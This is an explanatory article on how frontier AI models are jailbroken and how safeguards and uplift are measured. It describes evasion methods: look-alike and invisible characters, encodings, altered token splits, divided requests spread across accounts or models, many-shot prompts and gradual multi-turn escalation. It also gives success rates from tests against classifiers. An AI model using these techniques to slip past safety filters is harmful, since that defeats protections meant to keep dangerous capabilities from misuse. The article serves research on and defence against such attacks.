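# Obfuscation and Multi-Turn Jailbreaks of Frontier AI Models, and How Real Uplift Is Measured

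## How deployed models are guarded, and what counts as a jailbreak

A jailbreak is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards and obtains output the developer meant to block. Large language models, such as Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT series, write prose, code and plans on request. Most requests are harmless, but a small part of what the models can do, chiefly in biology, chemistry and computer security, could help someone cause serious damage. Developers try to withhold that part while leaving the rest open to anyone with an account. People get around the restrictions by disguising the text of a request, splitting it into parts, using a very long prompt, or leading up to the request over a conversation. Arguments about jailbreaks often confuse how often these techniques work with whether the output makes a malicious person more able to do harm.

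### How a model receives text

Software splits a user's text into tokens before the model processes it. A token is a word or a piece of a word, roughly three or four characters long according to *Context Windows Aren't Memory*, a newsletter guide for Claude users. The model works on the sequence of tokens and never directly on the letters, which matters when someone alters a word's spelling.

The context window is the amount of text a model can take into account at once. Anthropic compares it to working memory in *Context windows*, a page of its developer documentation, and distinguishes it from the much larger body of text the model was trained on. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026, has a window of one million tokens, enough for several long novels. Accuracy and recall get worse as the window fills.

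A chatbot's model keeps nothing between messages. Each time the user sends one, the software gives the model the whole conversation so far, including the model's own replies, with the new message at the end. A remark from the first minute can therefore still affect the reply an hour later. A safeguard that checks only the latest message receives much less of the conversation than the model does.

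### The layers of safeguards

Developers put several safeguards around a model and expect each to fail sometimes. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) calls this approach defence in depth.

The innermost layer is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline harmful requests. For GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model of September 2026, OpenAI drew the biology examples from both real traffic and synthetic prompts, and added adversarial training, in which the model practises on attempts to trick it. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that OpenAI trains this layer separately from the classifiers so that the two are less likely to share weaknesses. Refusal training also leads models to refuse some harmless requests. On OpenAI's own biology tests, Astra scored 0.998 for safe handling of the most severe prompts, up from 0.943 for its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, but its score for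 not turning away harmless prompts fell from 0.989 to 0.978. For accounts that it rates as higher risk, OpenAI also adjusts the point at which the model declines, as it announced in *Path to Astra* (2026).

Safety classifiers are AI systems, separate from the model, that read requests or answers and block those they judge dangerous. Users can't argue with a classifier as they can with the model, because it only sorts text, but they can still find wording that it sorts wrongly. Classifiers have to run on an enormous volume of traffic, so they are designed to limit the compute they use. Anthropic has described a two-stage system in which a lightweight probe screens every exchange by examining the model's activations, the numbers the model computes as it processes text. The probe passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier that reads both the user's side and the model's. The system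 adds about 1% to the compute required.

OpenAI built something similar for Astra. A fast classifier checks only whether a conversation touches on biology, chemistry or computer security. If it does, a slower model classifies the answer by type of threat and blocks it if the risk is high. For some higher-risk uses, another classifier monitors Astra's activations as it generates the answer. If the activations look dangerous, the system stops sending text to the user, runs a separate check, and then cancels the answer or lets it continue.

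The checks on Anthropic's Fable models also cover files, web search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, as Anthropic explains in *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*.

No classifier separates harmless from harmful requests perfectly, so a developer has to choose which errors it would rather make. Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. To pass, a request has to look clearly safe. Shortly after Fable 5 launched, for example, a writer for the newsletter Understanding AI asked it "What is protein?" and got a weaker model's answer, as described in *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*. Anthropic can widen or narrow the margin. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports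 that a retrained classifier cut biology-related interventions by about 85% in the company's own testing that August, although requests in fields such as virology and toxicology still set it off. The *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published a month later, says Anthropic chose a wider margin for computer security because the new model was better at hacking.

When a request to a Fable model is blocked, a less capable model usually answers instead, which is called fallback. Anthropic currently sends blocked biology and chemistry requests to Claude Opus 5 and blocked requests about offensive hacking techniques to Opus 4.8. The user sees a notice, and a label on the answer names the model that wrote it. When Fable 5 launched, Anthropic said that fewer than 5% of sessions involved any fallback. The weaker model can give less help with dangerous tasks, though it also has its own safeguards.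 Anyone assessing a supposed jailbreak of Fable should therefore check which model produced the answer. Programmers who connect their own software to Fable have to set up fallback themselves, and until they do, a blocked request ends without an answer from another model.

The outermost layer concerns accounts. A classifier that looks at one exchange can miss an attack spread over many, so developers also review stored traffic. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this purpose, and in 2025 it described running more powerful classifiers offline to find jailbreak attempts after the fact. OpenAI sends accounts that reach a set level of risk to a deeper automated review and sometimes to a person. It may then watch the account more closely, block more of its requests, remove access to the riskiest capabilities, or suspend or ban the user. OpenAI calls this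 a coarse tool because a security professional testing a client's network and a criminal preparing to steal from it can look very similar.

Both companies deal with that problem by vetting people. Anthropic states in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that Claude Fable and Claude Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable is open to everyone and has strong safeguards, which withhold an ability the model still has. Organisations with a legitimate need can apply for Mythos.

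Neither company claims that its layers of safeguards stop every jailbreak. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, Anthropic said it suspected that no provider could currently achieve perfect resistance to jailbreaks. OpenAI thinks some broad jailbreaks likely exist for any model built on deep learning. Both companies hope that an attack will take so much time and effort that monitoring catches it before anyone can use it at scale.

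### Four things that people call a jailbreak

Developers don't all use "jailbreak" to mean bypassing the same safeguards. Anthropic uses it for any technique that bypasses a model's safeguards. In its jailbreak tests, OpenAI uses it for prompts that defeat refusal training, and it runs those tests on the main model alone, without the classifiers that protect the product. On one set of high-risk biology prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 5.8% and Astra refused 97.3%. Because the classifiers were left out, these rates don't measure how often a customer would have received an answer to those prompts.

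In the mildest event called a jailbreak, a model politely refuses a request, the user rephrases or insists, and the model answers. Sometimes the refusal was a mistake; developers consider refusing legitimate requests a fault and try to train it out. Even when the refusal was right, the user has overcome only the model's own training, and the classifiers may not have triggered because there was nothing dangerous to detect. VPNCentral's *Anthropic Disputes Claude Fable 5 Jailbreak Claims After Pliny Posts Alleged Bypass* makes the same distinction between getting a model past a conversational refusal and defeating an external classifier in its account of one of the disputes over Fable 5.

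A user who gets a request past a classifier may reach only the safety margin. Anthropic calls this a minor jailbreak. The classifier should have blocked the request under the developer's own settings, but the request was very unlikely to be harmful, and the developer would prefer to allow such requests if it could tell them apart from worse ones. One difficulty is that the company that sets the margin also decides which breaches count as minor. At the end of June 2026, Anthropic put every jailbreak of Fable 5 reported by then in that category. It also acknowledges that a minor jailbreak can sometimes go beyond the margin into ambiguous territory. Anthropic has given outsiders some means of checking by publishing a list of what its cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block, from ransomware to ordinary debugging, though it warns that these boundaries may change.

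A narrow jailbreak unlocks only one specific behaviour. When that behaviour is harmful, Anthropic usually rates the severity as low to moderate, reasoning that the user is still blocked from other harmful behaviours. This seems right in all but a few cases. OpenAI prioritises broadly reusable attacks but also tracks failures on a single task if that task is a consequential step toward severe harm.

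A universal jailbreak is one technique that works on most harmful requests in a domain. Developers fear it most because serious harm tends to take many steps, and a universal jailbreak saves the attacker from finding a new trick for each one. The number of requests a technique must work on to count as universal differs between studies. In a 2025 trial of an early classifier system, Anthropic required a single jailbreak to get answers to all ten forbidden questions, and no participant managed it. In other writing that year, Anthropic described techniques that extract detailed and accurate information for the majority of questions in a domain. OpenAI requires the technique to succeed across many different prohibited requests without a redesign for each, but doesn't specify a number. A technique that got good answers to seven of the ten questions would not have counted as universal in Anthropic's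 trial, but might have under a majority standard. Readers therefore need to know the threshold to interpret a report that testers found no universal jailbreak.

Under these definitions, getting a model to reveal its system prompt is not in itself a jailbreak. The system prompt is the set of standing instructions that a company places before the user's first message. A user who gets Claude to recite its own has bypassed no safeguard, because Anthropic does not try to prevent this and publishes the prompts itself. A business that builds a product on someone else's model and wants its instructions kept private might fairly complain that a leak breaches confidentiality.

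Anthropic blocks attempts to extract the model's private reasoning, with no fallback, presumably to hinder rivals who would train their own models on it. A successful extraction would fully meet the definition of a jailbreak, but it would not bring anyone closer to a weapon. Whether something is a jailbreak depends on what the developer set out to prevent, so how dangerous it is has to be established separately.

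### Forbidden text and real ability

Uplift is how much better a person does at a harmful task with the model than with whatever else they could use. That includes search engines, textbooks and other AI models, so as these improve, an answer that gives a lot of uplift one year may give none a few years later.

Suppose a garage keeps its repair manuals behind the counter, and a customer talks the clerk into copying the page on replacing a timing belt. The customer now has forbidden text. If the public library has the same manual, the copy has only saved the customer a trip. If the clerk copied the page for a different engine, the customer is worse off than before. Even the right page may not be enough for someone who has never done such work, because it doesn't cover what to do when a bolt shears off halfway through. An experienced mechanic on the phone all afternoon would help far more.

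OpenAI reasons similarly about biological weapons. It worries less about a single answer that gets past one layer of safeguards, because it hypothesizes that an attacker would need repeated, tailored troubleshooting over many steps. The garage comparison fits computer security less well, because the text a model writes can itself be the working tool. Anthropic accepts that one output, such as a previously unknown critical flaw in widely used software, could be grave even if the jailbreak technique behind it is narrow or unreliable.

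Researchers study jailbreaks and uplift in several ways. Theoretical work suggests why a safeguard can miss content that the model behind it can interpret. Tests of models, many run or funded by the developers, measure how often attacks succeed under stated conditions. Trials with people compare how well participants do a task with and without a model, which is the closest anyone can safely come to measuring uplift directly. Misuse reports describe real offenders and victims, but they include only the offenders someone noticed.

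## Why disguised or divided text can pass a safeguard

A safeguard learns from examples, nearly all of them requests in ordinary writing. An attacker can make a request unlike those examples by disguising its characters, changing how it breaks into tokens, or dividing it into parts that each look harmless. This helps the attacker only if the model can still interpret the request, so an explanation has to cover both why the safeguard misses it and why the model can answer it.

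### Two causes in the training of models

In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) traced jailbreaks to two causes, one of which they called competing objectives. Developers train a single model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and decline harmful requests. These aims are usually compatible, but a user can word a request so that refusing would break an innocent-looking instruction, and then the training for helpfulness works against the training for safety. Instructions that made refusal awkward got GPT-4 to answer a quarter of 32 harmful requests drawn from developers' own tests. As a control, Wei and colleagues reversed the instructions, and GPT-4 answered none of the requests.

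The other cause is mismatched generalisation, in which safety training covers fewer kinds of input than general training. A model learns many languages, formats and encodings from the huge body of text used in its initial training. Refusal training uses far fewer examples, so the model may be able to read a request in an unusual form that it was never trained to refuse. The clearest evidence came from giving two models the same requests in a common text encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave confused or off-topic replies to 91% of them, while GPT-4, the more capable model, answered 34%. The weaker model was safer here only because it couldn't read the requests. Wei and colleagues concluded that making models larger would fix neither cause and might worsen mismatched generalisation.

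Developers can extend safety training to the attacks they know about, but this only partly solves the problem. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained to refuse harmful role play, and it refused every role-play attack in the study, but some other technique worked for each of the 32 requests. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion, that safety training tends to overfit to the patterns in its limited data. The success rates from 2023 are out of date. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) confirmed harmful answers in only 0.17% of fixed-template attempts against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.04% against Fable 5. But the explanation still applies to anything that learns from examples, including safety classifiers.

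### Disguised characters

Character obfuscation changes how text is written but leaves it readable to the model. The Unicode standard assigns each character a number, and some Greek and Cyrillic letters look just like Latin ones but have different numbers. Unicode also includes characters that take up no space on the screen. A person may notice nothing odd in a message that contains these characters, but the tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, produces different tokens. Encodings and ciphers rewrite the whole message.

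*Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) describes tests of a small classifier, built on the language model RoBERTa, that detects AI-written text. The detector caught every unaltered sample. Replacing 5% of the characters with look-alikes, about 15 in each text, let 13% of the samples through. Replacing 20% let 41% through, and further replacements made no difference. This is probably because look-alikes turn common tokens into rare or unknown ones that the detector has learned little about. A safety classifier built the same way should have the same weakness, though perhaps not to the same degree, because it judges what a text is about, while the detector judges its style.

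The main model understands disguised text better, probably because its general training included typing errors, mixed alphabets and many kinds of code. Whether it then refuses depends on its safety training, and open models vary widely. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reports that GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, resisted every category of disguise tested, while encodings worked on most of the other models. Among models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, one with 8 billion parameters resisted better than versions with 14 and 32 billion, so training may matter more than size.

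### Altered token boundaries

A tokenizer normally cuts a string into tokens in one standard way, although many other cuts would spell the same text. *Adversarial Tokenization* (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025) gives the example of "penguin", which the tokenizer of Meta's Llama 3 cuts into "p" and "enguin" but which could also be cut into "peng" and "uin". Refusal training uses only the standard cut. Geh and colleagues argue that its effect is therefore concentrated around that cut, while the meaning of the text fades only gradually as the cuts become more unusual. On three small open models, harmful requests with unusual cuts got more compliant answers than the same requests cut normally.

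In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) investigated why the meaning survives. They gave three models ordinary questions from 20 benchmarks, with the text split into tokens at random. Qwen 2.5 kept 93.4% of its normal performance, and 90.8% when every character was a separate token. OLMo 2, the weakest of the three, kept 73.1% and 62.0%. The models seem to treat the unusual splits as misspellings. A model with only general training continues in the same misspelt style and ends in nonsense, but the later training on instructions and answers that makes a chatbot useful also teaches it to reply fluently whatever state the question is in. This tolerance varies by language, according to *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages* (2026).

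Someone running an open model can choose the tokens directly, but a customer of a hosted chatbot can usually only send text, which the provider's software splits into tokens in the standard way. To change where the tokens divide, the customer has to alter the words, which is what token splitting means in practice. This can defeat a classifier that learned to recognise a dangerous word as one particular token. If the classifier and the main model use different tokenizers, the same alteration may cause the classifier to miss the word while barely affecting the main model.

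### Divided requests

Request splitting leaves the words readable but hides how they connect. The user scatters pieces of a request through longer harmless material in a single message and has the model put them together. Anthropic calls this a reconstruction attack and found that it could get past the input classifier in its first generation of safeguards. That classifier received every piece but did not detect the harmful request they formed. The main model can assemble the pieces because it routinely follows instructions about scattered material.

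A user can also divide a task over separate requests and combine the answers without the model's help. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) defines this kind of attack as one whose parts are harmful only in combination. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (2026) points out that if innocent people also ask for each part, a safeguard that judges every request alone cannot tell them from the attacker. Even if it understands each request perfectly, it must either turn innocent users away or risk giving the attacker a necessary piece. Keeping a record of earlier requests helps, but the safeguard may then wrongly group requests from unrelated people and block them. Splitting a task within one message is easier to defend against, because one classifier receives all the pieces.

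### What a weaker filter cannot recognise

Wei and colleagues argued for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safeguards should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter that can't decode an encoding can't flag a request written in it. But cost pushes developers toward less sophisticated safeguards. *Bypassing Prompt Guards in Production with Controlled-Release Prompting* (2025) argues that a guard model has to run on a smaller budget than the main model, because otherwise the developer could use the guard as the main model.

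*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) turned this argument into a theorem, which *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) revised. The theorem concerns a filter that reads prompts and does much less computation than the model. The filter's makers may query the model while training it, but in use the filter has no access to the model's internal workings. It must also let through a wide variety of harmless prompts. The proof relies on some standard cryptographic assumptions, chiefly that time-lock puzzles exist. These puzzles are quick to make but take a set, much larger amount of computation to solve.

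The classic time-lock puzzle starts with a number r and asks the solver to square it t times in a row, keeping only the remainder after division by n at each step. The answer is r^(2^t) mod n. More computers don't help, because each squaring needs the result of the one before. The maker chose n as the product of two primes, p and q, and can therefore take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1). For example, if r = 2, t = 10 and n = 7 × 11 = 77, the solver squares ten times, while the maker divides 2^10 = 1,024 by 6 × 10 = 60, keeps the remainder 4, and gets the answer from 2^4 = 16. Anyone could factor 77, but cryptographers assume that nobody else can find the shortcut when the primes are very large.

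The proof hides a harmful request inside such a puzzle, then hides the puzzle in the apparently random word choices of an innocent-looking prompt. A filter without time to solve the puzzle cannot distinguish this prompt from an innocent one, but the model has enough time to solve it, recover the request and answer it. So no external filter much weaker than the model can be guaranteed to work for every possible model.

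The proof doesn't show that every chatbot on sale has an undetectable jailbreak. Ball and colleagues built the model in their proof to look for these puzzles and solve them. In the 2025 version they conceded that its behaviour might be contrived, but replied that cryptographic oddities have foreshadowed real attacks before. In 2026 they added that an outside body's filter would have to work on whatever model it is given, so one counterexample is enough. This is a good reply to anyone who promises universal protection, but it has less force against a developer who guards one known model and can test it.

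The size of the computing gap between the model and the filter also matters. Ball and colleagues usually express it as t steps for the model and t^ε for the filter, where ε is between 0 and 1. If ε is one half, the filter takes a thousand steps when the model takes a million. The gap is smaller for a classifier with a tenth of the model's computing budget, and a theorem in this form doesn't show whether the same result holds there.

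Ball and colleagues' second theorem covers filters that read the model's answers, and it holds even when the filter has more computing power than the model. But it concerns answers whose harmfulness is very hard to judge. They accept that an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to recognise. Plainly written instructions for a weapon would be closer to that easy case than to the one in the proof.

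In small experiments with 1,097 known jailbreak prompts, 34% passed Llama Guard, an open filter from Meta, without any disguise. Five simple encodings raised this to between 66% and 88%. Google's ShieldGemma let through 79% of the undisguised prompts, which left little room for disguise to raise the rate. These figures count every prompt that passed the input filter, whether or not a model could then give a useful answer.

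Commercial systems have had the same weakness. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) reports that a team led by Jaiden Fairoze of Berkeley got forbidden answers from Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok with a puzzle that the models could solve but their filters could not. "We didn't really use any actual cryptography," Fairoze said. The experiment supports the practical worry about low-compute filters better than it supports the article's headline, which is broader than what the theorem proves.

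Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), reached a related conclusion in May 2026, that no finite set of guardrails can resist every adversarial prompt. The proof uses a different method, adapted from Kurt Gödel's proof that any sufficiently rich set of axioms leaves some truths unprovable. It does not show attackers how to find a prompt that works, as NIST's announcement of the proof (2026) explains. Vassilev recommends constant searching, frequent updates and plans for limiting damage, until a new exploit costs more to find than attackers can afford. Neither proof shows how high that cost is for a particular product, which developers can learn only through testing.

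### Cleaning the text

The simplest defence against disguised characters is normalisation, which means undoing the disguise before a classifier reads the text. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026), another study of AI-text detection, describes software that replaces look-alike letters from a prepared table, deletes invisible characters and tidies the spacing. The table is necessary because Unicode's clean-up rules treat look-alikes as separate letters and leave them unchanged. Cleaning text while the detector was in use protected the detector, but cleaning the training data as well removed disguised examples it could have learned from.

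Defenders can also treat the disguise as a warning sign. *Unvalidated Trust* (2025) recommends comparing the raw text with the cleaned version and raising an alert if cleaning removed hidden characters. It also recommends keeping the safeguard's tokenizer consistent with the product's, so that both handle unusual characters the same way.

In *Broken-Token*, Zychlinski and Kainan (2025) used a tokenizer to detect encoded text. Tokenizers give common strings their own tokens and break unfamiliar ones into small pieces, so encoded text uses more tokens. A 613-character passage took 128 tokens in plain English and 294 after a simple cipher. By counting characters per token, they separated about 20,000 plain prompts from 100,000 encoded ones with more than 99% accuracy. Chinese and Arabic look encoded by this measure, so the method needs a second tokenizer to identify them. It also can't distinguish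 harmful encoded messages from harmless ones.

These methods do little against a riddle, a code word or a request split into pieces, because the characters and tokens are ordinary. A classifier has to detect such requests from the meaning of the exchange.

### Reading the request and the answer together

Anthropic trained its first generation of Constitutional Classifiers on synthetic examples generated from a set of rules. One classifier checked the user's message and another checked the model's answer. Together they cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but raised computing costs by 23.7%. Because the second classifier never received the user's message, attackers could have the model answer in code words that looked innocent without that message.

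In January 2026 Anthropic published a new design, Constitutional Classifiers++. Its central part is an exchange classifier, which checks the user's message and then checks the answer together with that message as the model writes it. Code words in the answer are easier to recognise alongside the message that introduced them, and scattered fragments may become recognisable once the model starts to reassemble them.

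Anthropic tested each stage of the design by asking outside testers to find a single technique that would get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It recorded a high-risk vulnerability when a technique got answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Computing cost, first generation = 100 | Real traffic refused |
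|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First generation | 695,000 | 13 | 0.0187 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.0089 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage version | 569,000 | 5 | 0.0088 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.0051 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Reading both sides of the conversation roughly halved the rate of serious failures but took 50% more compute. Anthropic more than offset the increase by adding a lightweight first screen, which in the final system is an activation probe that passes on about 5.5% of traffic. The probe needs almost no extra compute because it only takes a weighted sum of activations the model has already computed. For an open model with 27 billion parameters, Anthropic calculated that a probe would use about 377,000 operations per token, compared with 8 billion for a small separate classifier. The probe and the classifier also tend to make different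 mistakes, so combining their scores works better than using either alone.

The probe also weakens the theoretical case against filters, because it reads the model's internals, while the input-filter theorem assumes a filter that can't. A model has to decode a disguised request to follow it, and the decoded content should leave traces in the activations. Anthropic argues that users will find the activations much harder to manipulate than the text, which is plausible, but a user might still manage it.

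Anthropic ran the final system in the background on a month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 conversations, and it refused 0.05% of exchanges. The rate of false refusals is at most that, since some of the refusals may have been justified. Anthropic compares this with 0.38% for the original system. However, the first-generation setup in its new tests refused only 0.073%, so the new design may account for only a small part of the improvement.

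The evidence on robustness is weaker than the evidence on cost. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system and found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours of work. The two-stage version's failure rate would predict one or two in that many attempts, so this result can't show that the final system is harder to break. Anthropic reports no universal jailbreak because no technique got answers to all eight questions at half the unguarded model's detail. But the one vulnerability appears to count as universal under the majority standard the same paper gives elsewhere. Experts outside the bounty programme also found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage version, with substantial effort and automated tools.

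### What a disguise costs the attacker

A disguise that gets past a safeguard can also make the model's answer worse. The model has to decode the request, keep track of the code while it works on the problem, and often write its reply in the same disguise, and it can make mistakes in each of these tasks. The tokenizer also splits encoded text into small, unfamiliar tokens, and Zheng and colleagues found that performance generally fell as the tokens got smaller. Code words and metaphors can blur distinctions that technical instructions depend on, and the user then has to translate them back correctly.

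The amount of accuracy a model loses when an attack disguises text varies widely. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on graduate-level science questions fell from 74% to 32% under one attack that Anthropic tried and to 49% under another. Anthropic worries that attackers will find disguises that reduce accuracy less. The loss may also shrink as models improve, since the strongest of the three models that Zheng and colleagues tested lost the least when its text was split in unusual ways.

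## What experiments show about long prompts and multi-turn conversations

An attacker can avoid that loss of accuracy by leaving the request in plain words and changing the text before it. After a long enough prompt or conversation, a model may answer a request it would refuse if asked on its own.

### Examples in a long prompt

Through in-context learning, a language model can learn a task from examples in its prompt, with no further training. Given a list of English words with their French translations, for instance, it will translate the next word. Anthropic's *Many-shot jailbreaking* (2024) explained how the same ability can override refusal training. The company's researchers filled a prompt with invented dialogue in which an assistant answered requests it should have refused, then put a real request at the end. The model still refused after a handful of examples, but after a very large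 number it tended to follow the pattern and answer. The attack had only recently become practical, because context windows grew from about 4,000 tokens at the start of 2023 to a million or more in some models a year later.

In the paper behind that announcement, also titled *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) found that five examples had no effect on Claude 2.0 and that 256 worked consistently. On yes-or-no questions that test for traits such as psychopathy, about 128 examples were enough for all five models they tried, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Mistral. The effect followed a power law:

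−E[log P(harmful answer | n examples)] = C × n^(−α) + K

P is the probability that the model gives a particular harmful answer after n examples, and E is the average over many requests. The left side measures how unlikely the answer is, so a lower value is better for the attacker. C sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, α sets how quickly the left side falls as examples are added, and K is a floor it cannot go below.

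In an invented case with a single yes-or-no question, C is 8, α is 0.5 and K is 0, so the right side is 8 divided by the square root of n. With one example, the right side equals 8 and the probability of the harmful answer is e^(−8), or about 0.03%. With 16 examples, the right side falls to 2 and the probability rises to 14%. With 64 examples, the right side is 1 and the probability is 37%, and with 256 they are 0.5 and 61%.

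Now suppose safety training doubles C to 16. The attacker needs 256 examples instead of 64 to reach 37%, but a longer prompt still works. To stop the attack at every length, a developer would have to bring α close to zero or raise K. Anil and colleagues found that both ordinary safety training and training on many-shot attacks of up to ten examples raised C and left α about the same. They also found power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, so lowering α might make models worse at learning those tasks. Larger models in the Claude 2.0 family needed fewer examples, presumably because they learn better from context.

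Changing the prompt before it reached the model worked better. A prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time on requests involving deception. Adding examples of refusals reduced the success rate only to 54%, but adding warnings before and after the prompt reduced it to 2%. Anil and colleagues had not yet tested whether the warnings made the model less useful.

Training looked more promising in a later experiment. In *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking*, Ackerman and Panickssery (2025) trained Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on attacks with dozens of examples. They also tested having the provider strip out the special markers that separate one speaker from another. Together, the two measures nearly flattened the curve, and at the longest prompts that fitted, up to 48 examples, the trained model almost never gave a harmful answer. It also refused fewer harmless requests than before.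 The longer attacks in the training data may explain why this worked better than Anthropic's attempt. But the model's context window held only 8,192 tokens. On one of the four datasets, they projected that the attack would start working again at about 256 examples, or 32,000 tokens, which is about a thirtieth of a million-token window.

### Length without examples

Extra text can change a model's behaviour even if the text contains nothing to imitate. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested agents, which are models that carry out tasks with software tools. The agents received harmful tasks followed by up to 200,000 random tokens. GPT-4.1-nano's refusal rate rose from about 5% to about 40%. Grok 4 Fast's started near 80% and fell by at least half, while GPT-5's stayed high.

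The padding also made some agents worse at their tasks. On harmless versions of the tasks, GPT-4.1-nano's score fell from 80% to 40% and Grok 4 Fast's fell to zero. Grok began to refuse less after about 5,000 tokens of padding, when it could still do the tasks, but with 200,000 tokens it could no longer do them. Hadeliya and colleagues suspect that some of the added refusals had nothing to do with safety training, which makes the refusal rate a poor measure of safety at these lengths.

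Models also differed over shorter texts. *LongSafety* (2025) reports that Llama 3.1 models became steadily less safe as the text grew, whereas GPT-4o's safety dropped sharply within the first 500 words and then changed little. A developer therefore can't use a refusal rate measured on short prompts to predict the rate on long ones, or even whether it will be higher or lower.

A long text can also hide what the user wants. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) found that most models refused harmful requests that a long text stated openly, but refused far less often when they had to work out the same aim from scattered fragments. The problem often grew with the length of the text. Models refused more often when they reasoned more before answering.

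### Gradual escalation

A user can also build up the context over several messages, starting with harmless questions on a related subject and moving toward the forbidden request in small steps, each following naturally from the model's last reply. Crescendo is the best-known version of this gradual escalation. Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2026) suggest in *MT-JailBench* that by the time the request becomes explicit, the model may have accepted the user's framing or written material that makes a refusal less likely. The model receives its own earlier replies with every new message, so they may work somewhat like the examples in a many-shot prompt.

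*A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) provides some direct evidence of this by comparing a model's activations for the same harmful reply with and without the conversation that led to it. With the whole conversation included, the activations looked more like those for harmless text than those for harmful text, and this shift grew over the turns. Crescendo also got past circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's output when its activations resemble those of harmful answers, because developers had trained the defence on single exchanges. The activation probes in newer classifiers might have the same weakness if their training data lacks long conversations.

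A safeguard that judges each message alone is unlikely to catch a multi-turn jailbreak. The last message may only ask for more detail on the previous point, a very common request whose meaning depends on what that point was. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) concludes that a detector has to consider the history of the dialogue, and classifiers that read the whole exchange are a step in that direction.

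### Spreading a task over turns, accounts or models

A user who splits a request never has to ask for the forbidden thing, as they eventually would in gradual escalation. How hard the splitting is to detect depends on where the parts end up.

If all the parts are in one conversation, a classifier that reads the whole conversation sees every part. If the user opens a new conversation for each part, the developer has to connect them through the account's stored traffic. When the user has several accounts, the developer must first work out that one person controls them. If the user spreads the parts across models from several companies, no developer has them all. The user might ask a model with safeguards for only the parts that are difficult but look innocent, and get the rest from a model without safeguards.

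Attackers have divided a task in this way in at least one real cyberattack. The method takes some skill, because the user has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers, and a novice may not know how. The success rates below don't measure this risk, because they come from tests in which each attack took place in a single conversation with a single model.

### Cisco's comparison of 15 models

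Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, compared single-turn and multi-turn attacks on 15 proprietary models for Cisco, a networking and security company. The single-turn tests sent the same 2,006 prompts to each model (30,090 in total). The multi-turn tests used 6,986 attacks within 1,456 conversations, and the attacker could adapt to the model's replies. Success rates ranged from 2.19% to 64.91% for single-turn attacks and from 7.89% to 88.30% for multi-turn attacks. The nine models below include all eight whose single-turn and multi-turn rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

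| Model | Single-turn success | Multi-turn success | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| GPT-5.2 | 4.74% | 23.50% | +18.76 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
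| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |

The other six, four Claude models and the two smaller versions of GPT-5.4, had multi-turn rates between 12.18% and 16.20%. Based on single-turn results alone, Nova 2 Lite would have ranked among the weaker models, although it had the lowest multi-turn rate. GPT-5.4 would have looked nearly as safe as Claude Opus 4.5, but it failed more than twice as often in multi-turn tests.

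Turning on reasoning mode, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, cut the success rate of multi-turn attacks on Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%. This is the cleanest comparison in the study because the model and the tests stayed the same. It fits the finding that more reasoning helps models refuse requests whose aims they have to infer, but it concerns only one model.

The type of attack mattered much less than the choice of model. Averaged over the models, success rates ranged from 20.04% for gradual escalation to 29.89% for role play. For each of the five attack types, the success rates for the most and least vulnerable models differed by about 80 to 89 percentage points.

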